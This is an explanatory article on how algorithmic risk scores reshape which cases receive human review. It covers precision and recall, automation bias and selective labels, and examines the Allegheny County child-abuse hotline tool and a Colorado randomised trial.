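# How automated risk scores change which cases receive human review

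## How a risk score decides which cases people review

A risk score is a number, computed from data about a case, that estimates how likely a specified bad outcome is. The case might be a telephone call about a child's safety, a defendant awaiting trial, a tax return, a breast X-ray or a social media post. In human review, a person with the power to decide what happens next examines the case. Institutions adopt risk scores mostly because their review capacity, the number of cases reviewers can examine in a given period, rarely keeps up with the number they receive. An agency without a score still has to choose which cases to review, and may take them in order of arrival, follow written priority rules or rely on the judgement of experienced staff.

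A risk score that changes which cases people review does not necessarily improve outcomes. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that a tool that predicts perfectly may change no outcomes if the people using it ignore it, while one that predicts poorly could conceivably help by making decisions more consistent.

### How a score is built

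Analysts take past cases with known outcomes, choose one outcome to predict, and fit a statistical model that relates it to the recorded facts. For a new case with recorded facts X, the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that the outcome Y occurs given those facts.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the risk-scoring tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses on its child-abuse hotline. Its developers trained it on the county's records of calls from April 2010 to July 2014. One model estimates the probability that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the probability that someone will call the hotline about the same child again. For each model, software sorts cases by probability into twenty equal-sized bands, numbered 1 to 20. The hotline worker sees the highest number that either model gives to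 any child on the call. Because the score is a rank, a 20 means that a case is in the riskiest twentieth, but how likely those cases are to end in a placement or another call depends on how common these outcomes are overall.

Choosing which outcome to predict needs as much care as building the model. Institutions seldom record exactly what they want to know, such as how ill a patient is, so analysts predict a substitute. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used score in American health care that predicted patients' future costs instead of their need for care. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced more barriers to getting treatment. The score looked accurate when analysts checked it against costs, but it understated how much care Black patients needed.

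### Ten thousand cases and 500 reviews

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 cases a year and 200 of them are serious. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are serious, is then 2%. The staff can review 500 cases. If they pick those at random, they will find about 10 serious ones (2% of 500).

Now suppose the agency gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Exactly 500 cases score 20, which is as many as the staff can review, so the agency sets its threshold there and flags all of them. If 120 of the 200 serious cases score 20, then precision, the share of flagged cases that are serious, is 120 out of 500, or 24%. Recall, the share of serious cases that are flagged, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The other 80 serious cases are among the 9,500 that nobody reviews.

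That is twelve times better than chance, but three in four reviews still find no serious case. Much of this comes from the low base rate, though reviewers may take it as a sign of a bad score. Even if a perfect score put all 200 serious cases in the top band, precision would reach only 40%, because the staff review 500 cases. The agency also cannot raise both precision and recall just by moving the threshold. If staff could review 1,000 cases, and the next band down held 30 more serious ones, recall would rise to 75% but precision would fall to 15%. Adding reviewers may still do more good than improving the score. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Perdomo in which, when resources are very tight, adding to them typically helps more than targeting them better.

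Real scores can perform much worse than this imaginary one. Liu and colleagues also cite an outside test of a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The alarm went off for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of the sepsis cases, whereas alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%.

### Four ways a score enters review

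An agency can use the same score as a gate, a default decision, optional information or a way to order a queue. That choice strongly affects how much room people have to use their own judgement.

A score used as a gate determines whether a person reviews a case. The agency reviews the 500 cases in the top band and automatically closes the other 9,500. This costs little, but errors below the threshold are final because nobody sees the 80 serious cases among those closed.

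A default decision is an outcome that follows from the score unless a person changes it. For example, every case in the top band might go to investigation unless a reviewer gets permission to release it. Reviewers can still override the score's recommendation, but doing so takes effort and perhaps an awkward conversation. An agency can therefore increase or reduce a score's influence on decisions by changing the paperwork, without changing the model. Workers at the Allegheny hotline see a score for most calls and may weigh it as they like, but a default applies to the calls with the highest predicted risk of placement, and workers need a supervisor's approval to turn those cases away.

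Some risk scores are optional information that reviewers can consult or ignore. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a statewide system of this kind. Each year, Wisconsin's education department predicts how likely every public middle-school student is to finish high school on time, and school staff can log on to a website to see the predictions. The department recommends, but does not require, that staff attend first to students in the high-risk group. About two-thirds of districts use the system regularly. The accuracy of such a score doesn't show how much, if at all, it changes which students staff help.

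When a risk score sets the order of a queue, people eventually review every case, but the score changes how long each one waits. Hospitals use such software to sort medical scans. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, count more than 87 of these products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Radiologists otherwise read scans in order of arrival, but the software moves a scan to the front if it flags a particular condition, such as a blocked artery in the brain. In the paper's simulations of brain imaging, waits fell considerably for patients with the conditions the software looked for, while patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. The simulations assume a single radiologist, the case in which these savings and delays are largest. Thompson, Levine and colleagues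 (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculated that reordering helps most in busy, short-staffed departments, where queues are longer.

When reviewers never reach the end of a list sorted by risk score, the score determines which cases they review, as well as the order. For example, if the agency's reviewers have worked down the list to case 500 when the year ends, case 501 goes without review.

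### When reviewers depart from the score

Suppose the agency's reviewers distrust the list, so they drop 150 of the 500 flagged cases at random and add 150 others. Of the flagged cases, 24% are serious, so the reviewers lose 36 serious cases and keep 84. If they choose the replacements at random from the 9,500 unreviewed cases, where fewer than one in a hundred is serious, they gain one or two. The number of serious cases reviewed falls from 120 to about 85.

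Now suppose the reviewers can partly tell which cases are serious, and 30% of the cases they add are serious. They gain 45 serious cases, and the total rises to 129. An override helps only when the added case is more likely to be serious than the one it replaces.

Reviewers would struggle to reach 30%, because they would have to find 45 of the 80 hidden serious cases with 150 picks. They would be unlikely to manage that without information the score lacks, such as what a caller said or how frightened she sounded. But fewer than 24% of the replacements need to be serious if reviewers are also good at dropping flagged cases that are probably harmless. For example, if only 9 of the 150 cases they remove are serious and 10% of the replacements are, they lose 9 serious cases and gain 15, which raises the total to 126.

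Reviewers can also err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence points against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a mistaken recommendation despite contrary information. They contrast both with algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes stop relying on it even when it would help them.

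In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists each read 50 breast X-rays alongside a rating they believed came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of X-rays that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*. The experimenters made up the suggestions and deliberately got 12 of the last 40 wrong, so these figures don't measure how often a working product misleads radiologists. Training may offer little protection. In a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI were offered optional chatbot advice. Those whose advice contained planted errors did worse at diagnostic reasoning than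 those whose advice was sound.

### Cases that lose review, and outcomes nobody sees

When reviewers can examine only a fixed number of cases, each case that a score adds displaces one they would otherwise have examined. The overall review rate can hide this change. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at the Allegheny hotline sent about 45% of calls to investigation both before and after the tool arrived, but with the tool they sent more of the highest-scoring calls and fewer of the low- and moderate-scoring ones.

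In the imaginary agency, switching from random choice to the score displaces about 475 of the 500 cases that staff would otherwise have reviewed. About 4 of those 475 are serious, while 114 other serious cases gain a review, so the switch looks excellent. It would look less so if the score replaced the judgment of experienced staff. If they had been finding 60 serious cases, 40 of them in what is now the top band, the score would add 80 serious cases and lose 20 that staff used to catch. The agency might well accept that trade.

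The agency would also have trouble finding out about the serious cases it missed. Institutions learn the truth mainly about the cases they review, a problem known as selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where records show whether a child went into foster care only for the reports that staff chose to investigate. Nobody knows what investigating the others would have led to. The agency in our example can calculate its precision because it reviewed all 500 flagged cases and found 120 serious ones. But it doesn't know that it missed 80 others, or that there were 200 in total, so it can't estimate its recall unless staff also review a random sample of the unflagged cases.

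The gap carries over into the next version of the score. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem formally. Analysts want P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the facts. If they train only on cases that a person chose to act on, they get P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the person chose to act. The model then describes the kinds of cases that people already thought worth reviewing, and may be badly wrong about the kinds they usually passed over. Successful reviews also distort the data, because a case in which a reviewer prevented harm is recorded as one in which no harm occurred.

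### How researchers tell what a score changed

Comparing results before and after an agency adopts a risk score doesn't separate the score's effect from other changes at the time. Say the agency found 60 serious cases in the year before it adopted the score and 120 in the year after. The score may have caused the increase, or more serious cases may have come in, the agency may have hired staff, or a scandal may have made everyone more careful. New scores also often arrive as part of a wider reform. Liu and colleagues give the example of American criminal courts, where it is hard to tell how much risk scores changed jail populations because reform-minded prosecutors were making changes at the same time.

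A randomised trial randomly assigns which cases, reviewers or offices get the score. The groups then differ in other respects only by chance, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is the effect of the score. The comparison can mislead if both groups share the same reviewers, because time spent on one group's cases reduces the time available for the other's.

A regression discontinuity compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but only the cases above the threshold are flagged, so a jump in outcomes there suggests that the flag caused it. The estimate holds only for cases close to the threshold.

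A difference-in-differences study takes the change in places that adopted the score and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not. If discoveries rose by 60 in offices that adopted the score and by 40 in offices that did not, the estimated effect is 20. That estimate is right only if discoveries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the score, which nobody can observe.

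These designs measure different effects. A trial that gives the score to some offices and withholds it from others can capture the whole effect of having a score, including the effect on cases that lose their review. A regression discontinuity measures only the effect of a flag on the case that receives it, so its estimate would be just as favorable if each flagged case took its review from a more deserving case far down the list.

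### High risk and high benefit

A high risk score means that a bad outcome is likely, but a review may do little to prevent it. Let Y(0) denote whether the outcome occurs without a review and Y(1) whether it occurs with one. A risk score is at best an estimate of Y(0). The benefit of a review is the harm it prevents, which is the expected value of Y(0) − Y(1), so ranking cases by risk can differ greatly from ranking them by benefit.

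Suppose that most serious cases in the agency's top band are too far along for a review to help, so a review averts harm in only one of every ten. Reviewing all 500 cases in the band then averts 12 harms. The next band down has just 30 serious cases, but reviews avert harm in half of them, which makes 15. If the agency can review only 500 cases, it should review the second band, even though the risk there is a quarter as high.

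Some decisions require only a prediction of risk. Liu and colleagues use an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella because everyone knows what an umbrella does. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it.

Most of the evidence that ranking people by risk differs from ranking them by benefit comes from interventions other than review, but the same reasoning applies. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses randomised trials of reminders to renew financial aid applications, involving more than 53,000 New York college students. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Giving priority to the students least likely to file did very poorly. The best rule put students with middling chances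 of filing first and those with the lowest chances last. The paper estimates that using this rule to remind half the students would achieve about 75% of the gain from reminding them all. In medicine, *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. The treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points among patients chosen for high blood pressure, and by 9.36 points among patients chosen for their estimated benefit. Some difference is expected when patients are selected on estimated benefit, but this one is strikingly large.

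Institutions still rank cases by risk, partly because they can estimate risk from old records. To estimate benefit, they need comparable cases that did and did not get the intervention, preferably assigned at random. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that targeting by risk tends to beat random choice, and that real datasets can be too limited to show reliably who benefits. Where the estimates were good enough, targeting by benefit did better unless policymakers cared very strongly about helping those at highest risk, however little it helped them. Some policymakers do have that priority, which is a moral position that data can't refute.

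For review in the strict sense, part of the benefit is a more accurate decision, which makes the case for separating risk from benefit even clearer. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats doctors' time as a fixed amount to divide among photographs of the eye, which doctors or software can check for damage caused by diabetes. It ranks the photographs by the doctors' expected error minus the software's expected error. The software alone handles those at the top of the ranking, and the doctors spend all their time on the rest. Doctors working alone made errors on about 5.5% of photographs, the software alone on about 4%, and the best division of labour on about 3.5%. A doctor's opinion may add little when the software gives a 99% chance of disease, even though the risk is very high, and may help far more when the software gives a 50% chance.

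The Wisconsin school system shows that a risk score can be accurate without clearly benefiting the people it scores. Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97% of students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. They used a regression discontinuity to compare students on either side of the threshold for the high-risk group. The high-risk label may have raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The researchers suggest one possible explanation is that schools had too little guidance and too few resources to help the students who were flagged.

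## Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, where the score sets a default

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. Since August 2016, staff on its child-abuse hotline have used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help choose which reports of neglect the county investigates. A person considers every report, with or without the score. Investigations, in which a caseworker visits the home, are the scarce kind of human review. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the county carries out about as many as its resources allow. The default decision for reports with the highest scores is to investigate.

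### From the phone call to the investigation

When a teacher, police officer, hospital, relative or anonymous caller makes a report, state officials first sort it into one of two legal categories. If it alleges abuse, Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate, whatever the score. If it alleges neglect or some other risk to the child, such as a parent's drug use, the county may investigate the report or close it. About four in five reports are discretionary in this way, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Staff also have no choice when the family already has an open case. The score can therefore affect the decision to investigate only for discretionary reports about families without an open case.

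*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes what happens to such a report. A hotline call screener spends 25 to 35 minutes taking the call, collecting information and writing it up. The screener can look up everyone involved in a county database that links records from many public services. The screener runs the tool and sees its result only after these steps. The screener then recommends investigating the report, closing it, or sending someone to the home for a brief assessment first, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

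If the county investigates, a caseworker from a different office visits the family, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The caseworker never sees the score. The county may then open a case and offer or require services. In the most serious cases, a court orders the child removed from home.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a researcher's account of visiting the hotline office, describes one decision. A relative had reported that the parents of a one-year-old were using cocaine, keeping a filthy house and leaving the child alone. Someone from the county visited and found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and an employed father who said he had recently started using drugs again. The screener ran the tool, which rated the family high-risk, and decided to investigate. The score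 may have tipped the decision, or the father's admission may have been enough. A single case can't show which, so researchers have had to compare thousands of cases.

### The score and its two defaults

The tool uses records about the children, their parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrators. The records cover earlier reports to the hotline, contact with child protection, courts, jail and other county services, and details from birth records. The tool does not use race as an input. The developers began with about 800 items of data on nearly 77,000 reports, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

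The county later dropped one of the original tool's two predictions, the likelihood of another call to the hotline, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates only how likely a court is to order a child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The score still runs from 1 to 20.

Removal from the home is an imperfect measure of harm. It misses children who suffer at home without anyone finding out, and it wrongly counts as harmed those whom a court removes but who would have been safe at home. A family that public agencies know well may also have a fuller record than an equally troubled family that has avoided them.

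Two rules, which the county calls protocols, turn some scores into default decisions:

- **High-risk protocol.** If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the default is to investigate. Closing the report requires a supervisor's explicit approval.
- **Low-risk protocol.** If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the report. Staff can investigate anyway without special approval.

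In both situations the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of a number. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Overriding a high-risk default takes more effort than overriding a low-risk one, which suits an agency that worries more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

In 2016 the county had only a high-risk rule, which it called a "mandatory screen-in" even though supervisors could override it. It added the low-risk protocol in November 2018, at first for only about 4% of reports, and widened it in October 2019. The tool appears to have remained in use in 2026. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, revised May 2026) describes it in the present tense and calls the version introduced in July 2019 the latest.

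### Which reports gained and lost an investigation

Before August 2016, screeners could consult the same database, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county couldn't confirm that they had checked it. They rarely learned what happened to the families whose reports they had closed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that in those years staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Analysts calculated these risk scores afterwards, so the figures show how often staff and the score would have disagreed, which isn't quite the same as how often staff were wrong.

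De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions on 11,802 reports from two periods, January 2015 to July 2016 and August 2016 to December 2017. Among reports that qualified for a mandatory investigation, or would have qualified had the tool existed, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Most of the increase came in the month the county introduced the tool. Since the overall investigation rate hardly changed, these additional investigations displaced others among reports with low and moderate scores. The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with the county's statement that staff had closed only one in four of the highest-risk reports, though the county may be counting a narrower group.

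A later evaluation found the same pattern over a longer period. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that by 2019–2021, staff were substantially more likely than before the tool to investigate high-risk neglect reports and less likely to investigate low-risk ones. The overall chance of an investigation had risen by only 2 percentage points.

Supervisors could override the default. An early study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which the county summarises, found that they did so for about a quarter of mandatory investigations. Screeners also rated each report themselves, for risk and for the threat to the child's safety, and their decisions followed these ratings more closely than they followed the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found more overrides, with staff investigating only 66% of the reports that the tool had labelled mandatory. The default still considerably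 changed which reports the county investigated, even though staff set it aside roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

### When the displayed scores were wrong

For its first two and a half years, the tool sometimes showed screeners the wrong score. Faulty database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so a parent with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Other inputs differed for ordinary reasons, such as staff later identifying a different person as the perpetrator. Screeners didn't know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high.

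The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity, because no agency would deliberately show staff false scores about children in possible danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score that each screener should have seen and compared it with the displayed score. Screeners' decisions tracked the correct score more closely than the displayed one. If screeners had followed the display blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was right.

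The clearest evidence comes from reports whose displayed scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. After the investigation, caseworkers accepted for services more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Staff also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

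Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated reports with overstated scores about as often as reports with accurate ones. They showed some resistance in the top band, where they investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly labelled as mandatory investigations, compared with 66% of all reports with that label.

These results count against the simplest form of automation bias, in which staff simply follow the score. Screeners often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, and so avoided many errors of omission. But the study doesn't show that they noticed anything wrong with the score. The correct facts were still in the database, so a screener who ignored the tool and read the file would also have made decisions that tracked the correct score. Even the "correct" score is only the model's estimate and may not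 reflect the child's actual situation.

The study also does not rule out errors of commission. Staff investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled families, but nobody knows what share they would have investigated without the label. If that share is 40%, for example, the default drew many families into needless investigations, whereas a share of 57% would mean the label had no effect.

Among reports that should have received the mandatory label, staff investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that screeners used good judgement, but it also makes it harder to attribute the rise from 58% to 71% to the displayed scores. Perhaps the fault mostly affected families with long records, whom staff would have investigated anyway. Training and the attention around the launch may also have changed how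 screeners read files.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would cope as well as those who had worked without it. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this with nearly 29,000 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, with 16 junior screeners who had started after it and 49 temporary staff. The three groups received reports with similar scores. Senior screeners recommended more investigations at almost every score, and the decisions of less experienced staff followed the score more closely.

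The study found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the study measured whether decisions matched the score, not whether they were good. It also implies that the score could gain influence as older staff leave, even if the model and protocols stay the same.

### Did the new selection protect children better?

The county commissioned an independent evaluation from two Stanford researchers, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). The evaluation counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. It counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. By these measures, investigations became more accurate after the county introduced the tool, although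 part of the gain faded. Decisions to close reports may have become slightly less accurate. The gain in investigation accuracy faded faster for Black children, leaving no significant overall improvement compared with white children.

Both measures have problems. A second report may mean that the county missed a danger, or only that a neighbour keeps calling. The county also made other changes when it introduced the tool. It gave screeners a larger role in recommending decisions. It had required a brief home assessment if a child under seven was present, and it lowered that threshold to four. The small loss of accuracy in closing reports was concentrated among children aged four to six, who lost this safeguard, so the tool may not have caused it.

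De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in county policy that could explain the jump in investigations of high-scoring reports, and Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of no related changes to the screening process at the time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, however, list several such changes. Any comparison of the years before and after August 2016 therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the policies that accompanied it. The county did not withhold scores from a random group of reports, unlike the agency that tested a similar tool in the field experiment *Better Together* (2025).

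Rittenhouse and colleagues measured missed cases by counting reports that staff had closed but in which a child entered foster care within six months. Such cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of neglect reports involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. The whole improvement came from high-scoring reports. Missed cases remained about as common among low- and medium-scoring reports, which staff investigated less often than before. This is the best available evidence on Allegheny's displaced cases, and it is encouraging. But a child whom staff pass over usually enters foster care only if someone makes another report, so the measure leaves out harm that nobody reported.

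The same paper found that a smaller share of neglect reports led to investigations that confirmed no allegations. The share fell from 22% to 18% for reports involving white children and from 25% to 20% for those involving Black children. The equivalent shares rose for abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of score, so a general improvement in report quality doesn't explain the fall.

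The second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also used abuse reports for comparison. The county's Department of Human Services says that repeat reports within six months became less common after neglect reports, except in the highest-risk group, and more common after abuse reports. The share of investigated reports that led to an open case fell by 20% for neglect and 18% for abuse, so the tool probably caused little of the decline. Much of the evaluation's post-launch period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers could only adjust for statistically.

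*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) tested whether investigations help children, using a regression discontinuity at the threshold for a default investigation. In the two months after the report, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care than those just below. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, which the researchers attribute to investigators discovering crimes in the home. The health benefits seemed to come from the investigation itself rather than from removing children or jailing parents. This is stronger evidence of benefit than a before-and-after comparison could provide, but it applies only to families near the threshold.

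### The gap between Black and white families

About 13% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but roughly half of neglect reports involve a Black child. Before the county introduced the tool, it investigated those reports at a rate 11 percentage points higher than reports involving white children. Critics feared that a score built from public agencies' records would widen this gap.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019 and estimated that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because reports involving Black children tended to have higher scores. But even among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the county investigated those involving Black children about 6 points more often. A default can shrink this second part of the gap because it pushes staff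 towards treating reports with the same score alike. The estimates fit that explanation, since the gap narrowed by 6 points out of about 9 among reports scoring 18 to 20, where the default usually applied.

Reports involving Black children had also been about 3.5 percentage points more likely to end in a removal within three months, and the tool reduced this gap by an estimated 1.7 points. The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison with abuse reports and is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Since caseworkers and courts don't see the score, any effect on removals must come from a change in which families the county investigates.

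There are reasons for caution. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with it on other projects, and have interests in a data-analytics company, all of which they disclose. Their estimate for investigations assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The paper finds no steady trend in the gap before 2016, which supports the assumption, but its yearly figures show the overall gap falling sharply at first and then partly returning. Only among high-scoring reports did the reduction last. (The county's 2024 summary quotes larger reductions, from an earlier draft.)

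Other studies of the same hotline give the finding weaker statistical support, though the direction is fairly consistent and the size is uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities in its first 17 months. In the second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, about the same proportion as Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated, but the county's summary doesn't mark that result as statistically significant.

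The gap can also narrow without a drop in investigations of Black families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports that qualified for a mandatory investigation, investigations became more common for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise think the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to the pool.

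A separate group of researchers, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), found that if the score had made the decisions alone, it would have produced a much wider gap than the workers did. Their paper has the same title as the GroupLens account. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives their corrected figures for neglect reports, counting children instead of reports.

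| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone, 2016–2018 (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The simulation isn't directly comparable to what the county did, because it sends every child in the "high" category to investigation. That is 58% of all children, far more than the county investigated. A stricter threshold would have produced a smaller gap. But in the same analysis, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children qualified for a mandatory investigation. Even if the county had investigated only those children, the gap would have been almost 12 points, so the main finding still holds.

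Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the exercise is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. This fairly answers anyone who cites the 18-point gap as an effect of the tool. The simulation is still useful, since the county can strengthen its defaults at any time and the simulation indicates where full automation would lead. The two sets of findings are also compatible. Black families receive higher risk scores on average, so following the score in every case would widen the gap. But staff treated families with equal scores unequally, so a default for the highest scores could narrow it.

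The corrected data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, the score alone matched later outcomes more often than workers did (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected version workers were ahead (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate, and note that workers aren't trying to predict the outcomes that the score predicts.

### What screeners and families object to

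For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched screeners at work and interviewed them. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they found that screeners used the details of an allegation to form a view of what was causing the family's problems, and relied on the score or overruled it accordingly. This fits what happened when the displayed scores were wrong, since a screener with a coherent picture of the family can compare the score against it.

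Even after training, the screeners didn't know which facts the tool used or how much weight each carried. Some ran it again with slightly different information to see what would change, which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes as a kind of game that colleagues played together to learn about the tool. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. A default is supposed to work this way, but it also means that some investigations may go ahead because an override was too much trouble.

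Workers interviewed for the GroupLens account thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services. One said that "if you're poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher" than a similar family with private insurance. Most thought this made the tool racially biased, because Black families often have longer histories with these services. A few said they deliberately tried to correct for the bias, but most said they just judged each family's present situation and gave little weight to something like a prison sentence ten years earlier.

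Parents and others with experience of the system were more hostile. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports on seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Many saw predictive tools as extending surveillance by agencies that punish families more than they help them. They expected the tools to perpetuate racism, objected to using demographic details and postcodes, and wanted affected families to have more say. Some said the county should give the money to families instead.

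In its summary, the county says these concerns don't appear justified and notes that nobody showed the participants the evidence that such tools had narrowed racial gaps. That evidence counters the prediction that the tool would make disparities worse, but it has no bearing on whether a county should use a family's jail, court and welfare records to decide whether to investigate them, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The 35 participants can't represent all the families the tool scores, but studies of accuracy don't settle those questions either.

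Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have introduced similar tools. Oregon stopped using its own after concerns that it might disproportionately affect Black families, and California's social services department dropped plans for one, partly for the same reason.

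## Child-protection teams who may consult the score or ignore it

Some child-protection agencies show staff a risk score but attach no default decision to it. Unlike in Allegheny County, staff at these agencies can close a high-scoring report without a supervisor's special approval. Such a score can change which families an agency investigates only by changing what staff notice or believe.

The most detailed evidence comes from a randomised trial that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe in *Better Together*. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County, and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams investigated high-scoring children about as often whether or not they could see the score, but children whose scores they could see went on to have fewer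 injuries.

### The team meeting

Three or four teams, each with about five social workers, meet every weekday morning to go through new reports. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes into a shared document. The team hears the caller's account read aloud and discusses it, and members must all agree on whether to send an investigator. The county investigates about 30% of these reports, compared with a national average of 50%. Many of the families it doesn't investigate never learn that anyone reported them.

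During the trial, one member, usually the supervisor, opened the scoring tool after the reading. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. As in Allegheny, the score ranked children by their estimated chance of removal from home within two years. A small chart showed these chances, which were below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

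The developers had trained the tool on about 500,000 records of reported children. It drew mostly on the household's earlier contact with child protection, nearly all of which the team could look up anyway. It left out the current allegation, because the text of new reports doesn't reach the state servers that compute the score.

The county trained workers with examples in which the score and state law could lead to different decisions. A child with no history might get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history might score near 20, but the team shouldn't investigate if what the caller describes is not abuse or neglect under state law.

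### How the trial assigned families

The first time a household was reported during the trial, a computer randomly assigned whether the team would see its scores. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The tool displayed no score for households in the control group, and the team worked as usual. The same teams handled both groups and knew about the trial.

Because the two groups shared reviewers, Grimon and Mills checked whether control families fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

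Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. They may have looked at it in a higher share, since some probably did so without making a note.

### Similar investigations by score, fewer injuries

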